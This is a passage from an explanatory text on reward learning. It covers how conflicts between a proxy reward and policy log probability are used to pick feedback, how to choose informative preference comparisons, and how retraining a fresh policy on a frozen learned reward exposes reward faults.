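conflict = |standardised proxy reward − standardised log probability|

The method standardises reward and log probability across several responses to the same prompt. If a summary's reward is 1.8 standard deviations above average and its log probability is 0.4 below, its conflict is 2.2. The method selects prompts with a high average conflict and a low Kendall's tau between the two rankings. It then asks for feedback on their responses, updates the reward model and trains the policy again.

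In the safety experiment, the base policy had learned seven categories of harm and the reward model eight, with one in common, so neither had learned five of the dataset's 19 categories. In the helpfulness experiment, the two models trained on mostly different parts of a dataset. Feedback came from stronger reward models or GPT-4o, not from people. There was no limit on the number of labels, so the conflict threshold determined how many the method requested. The table shows the method's results with feedback from reward models, next to results for the same number of randomly chosen responses.

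| Task | Conflict threshold | Random choice | High-conflict choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| Helpfulness | 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| Helpfulness | 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 |
| Safety (lower is better) | 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| Safety | 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| Safety | 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 |

Without new feedback, the scores were −2.32 for helpfulness and 3.92 for safety. Feedback on high-conflict responses gave better results than feedback on randomly chosen ones in every row. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues also conclude that severe conflicts are the most useful, because results were better at high thresholds, which select fewer responses. The evidence for this is weaker, because randomly chosen responses also gave their best results at the highest threshold, with the fewest labels.

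The method can't find faults that the proxy and the base policy share. If the base policy often writes padded summaries and the proxy rewards padding, the two don't conflict. Longer texts also tend to have lower log probabilities, so the score may partly measure length.

*RLTHF* (2025) applies a similar idea to labels from a language model. It uses a reward model trained on those labels to identify which ones are probably wrong, and sends these to people.

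### Choosing informative comparisons

When the reward is a weighted sum, designers can calculate which comparisons would tell them most about the weights. Suppose the judgements so far fit two sets of weights equally well. In the order consistency, coverage, brevity, these are 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5, 0.3, 0.2. The learner uses the Bradley-Terry model with β at 5 and can ask about one of three pairs:

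| Pair | Score differences | First summary wins, weights 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.1 | First summary wins, weights 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B from the running example | 0.3, −0.4, 0.4 | 29% | 63% | about 12 |
| Two similar summaries | 0.05, 0.05, 0 | 56% | 55% | about 39,000 |
| One summary better at everything | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 87% | 86% | about 5,000 |

The last column shows how many comparisons of that kind, on different documents, would on average make one set of weights 20 times as likely as the other. The learner should ask about A and B, because the two sets of weights predict different winners. Comparing the similar summaries would provide almost no information, even though its outcome is uncertain, because both sets of weights give each summary close to a 50% chance of winning.

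With many possible sets of weights, the learner can use a rule from the theory behind reward repair, which picks the pair with the largest value of

√(dᵀ V⁻¹ d)

Here d is the vector of score differences between two outputs, and V is the sum of the outer products of such vectors over past comparisons, plus a small constant that keeps it invertible. The value is large when d points in a direction that past comparisons rarely covered.

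The rule addresses the earlier problem of two proxies with a correlation of 0.95. After many random comparisons, a pair that differs in opposite directions on the two proxies scores about six times as high as a pair that differs by the same amount in the same direction. The new information, relative to what the learner already has, is proportional to the square of the score, so the first pair provides about 39 times as much.

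Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues analyse a version of their method that uses this rule. They prove that if the reward is linear and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. They didn't use the rule in their experiments because it is impractical for neural-network rewards, but it is easy to calculate for a few metric weights.

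Selecting samples by simpler measures of uncertainty has worked less well. Ye and Benton tried choosing the outputs on which the grader's scores varied most, or those on which the grader and expert differed most, but neither method beat random choice. In the reward-repair experiments, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain predictions generally required more preferences than making comparisons with the reference policy. Conflict-based selection did beat random choice, so whether selection helps probably depends on what it measures.

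Judgements chosen to be informative can't also give an unbiased win rate, because they aren't a random sample. With 154 comparisons, the assistant's designers could use 47 random ones for each of two checks and have 60 left for informative pairs. Each check would reliably detect a fall in the win rate only if it dropped to about 30%. The informative pairs could settle about five questions as clear-cut as the choice between the two sets of weights above.

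### Retraining from scratch

A policy can perform well even when the learned reward is faulty, because the two were trained together. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by freezing the learned reward, training a new policy on it from a random start, and measuring the new policy's true reward.

In a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of preference collection while keeping the number of preferences the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. Longer training between rounds improved the original policies but made the new ones worse. They suggest that the preferences came to cover mostly good behaviour, so the reward gave poor guidance to a policy that was still behaving badly.

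In a simpler task, an agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely entered the other room, so the learned reward there was mostly arbitrary and sometimes very high. Some new agents pursued these false rewards and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same with one reward model or five, so testing only them would have missed the difference. Both tasks were simple and used preferences generated from a known reward.

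The repaired rewards of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mostly passed a similar test. New policies came close to the best possible results in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. But the insulin policy eventually got worse when it was trained for much longer than in the original runs, so even a reward that passes may be reliable only for a limited amount of training.

Learned metric weights could fail this test if the learner lowered brevity's weight after the assistant had learned to be brief. A new assistant trained with the final weights might then never learn to be brief. Designers could still use the original assistant, but they shouldn't train another model with the final metric weights without checking that model's summaries with readers.
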